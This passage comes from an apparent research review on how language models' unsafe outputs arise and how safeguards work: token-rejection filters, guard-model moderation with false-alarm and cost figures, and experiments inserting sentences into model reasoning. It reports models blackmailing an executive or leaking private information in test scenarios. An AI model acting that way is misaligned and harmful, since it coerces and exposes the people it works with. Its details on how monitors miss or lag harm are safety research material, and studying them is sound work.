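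The pattern of rejected tokens could still separate the views. Both models in the opening section's worked example respond unsafely 10% of the time. With c set at 0.5, the filter would reject "Sure" from the model that starts with either "I" or "Sure", because V would fall to 0.18. For the model whose unsafe probability moves by 0.01 at each token, V would fall to 0.5 in a fifth of responses, and the filter would then reject an average of 50 draws before the response became certain to be safe. If the prompt had already made an unsafe answer nearly certain, the filter would reject almost every candidate from the first token.

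### Moderators that read partial outputs

A simpler safeguard is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the unfinished response and stops it if it looks harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. It flagged 91% to 95% of responses after 500 forced harmful tokens. When they ran it throughout ordinary responses from Gemma, it also wrongly flagged 13.2% of answers to general knowledge questions and 6.7% of programming answers. The classifier that reads Gemma's internal state wrongly flagged 0.3% of the general knowledge answers and none of the programming answers.

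Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A moderator that checks every 25 tokens examines a 500-token response 20 times. If each check has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, almost 10% of harmless responses will trigger at least one. Checking less often reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text reach the user before the moderator stops the response.

Guard models also have to reread the text at each check. For a 10,000-token response, one check took nearly half a second and used 938 megabytes of memory. The classifier on the generating model's internal state took about 25 milliseconds and used 2 to 3 megabytes, because it reused calculations that model had already made. The classifier requires access to that state, which outside users of a hosted model usually lack.

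When a moderator detects harm, this shows only that the harm was recognizable by the time of the check. The outcome may have been settled much earlier.

### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

A failed intervention can also be misleading. Macar and colleagues tried to stop models from blackmailing an executive, or from exposing private information in a similar whistleblowing scenario, by adding one sentence to the models' reasoning. The sentence expressed, for example, doubt, an ethical concern or an alternative plan. They wrote it themselves or took it from the reasoning of another model or of the same model in a different run.

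These insertions changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The researchers then let the model write many next sentences from the same point and chose ones that expressed the intended idea. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100% for some ideas. An experimenter who tried only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that the reasoning at that point did not affect the outcome.

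Macar and colleagues also looked at the text immediately around each added sentence in the blackmail scenario:

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The plan changed almost as often after a handwritten sentence as after a resampled one, so something else must explain most of the difference in the final outcome. Macar and colleagues report that models often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences that fit the context poorly. A model may have changed its plan for a line or two and then gone back to blackmail.

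The next token depends only on the text so far, so a sentence has the same effect in the same place whether or not the model wrote it. The resampled sentences must therefore have differed in content or wording. Some may have expressed more than the intended idea. For example, "I'm not sure about this, so I'll ask the board for more time" expresses doubt, but it also replaces the plan to blackmail. The researchers chose sentences by how close their meaning was to the idea, which would not necessarily exclude such additions.

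A large effect from a resampled sentence is also weak evidence of what usually decides the outcome, unless the model writes such sentences fairly often. A sentence can prevent most unsafe outputs even at a point where random sampling normally has almost no effect on the outcome, as with forcing "Safety" at the start of the reasoning.

### Results that would favor each view

A fairer test starts from unsafe responses the model wrote itself and has the model redraw the text from different points. The views predict different results:

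| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A few pivotal tokens | Restarting just before one of these tokens prevents many unsafe endings, while restarting just after it prevents far fewer |
| The opening | Restarting before the first few words prevents many unsafe endings, while restarting after them prevents few |
| The prompt | Even a completely new response usually ends unsafe, but changing the request changes the outcome |
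| Many small steps | The further back the restart, the more unsafe endings it prevents, with no large change at any one token |

Ko and colleagues' deletion test ran this kind of experiment on wrong answers in mathematics, resampling solutions from just before and just after a cliff. SafeToken, the inserted headers and Qi and colleagues' training do not meet this standard for unsafe answers, because they add text the model would not have written or change the model itself.

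Forced interventions would be more informative if researchers repeated them at many positions. If SafeToken worked just as well 400 tokens into the reasoning, its success at the opening would not be evidence that the opening is special. Zhang and colleagues inserted their header at different depths, and in most of the models with strong safety training, it produced refusals more than 95% of the time at every depth they tested. The effect therefore seems to come from the header itself and not from a turning point in the text.
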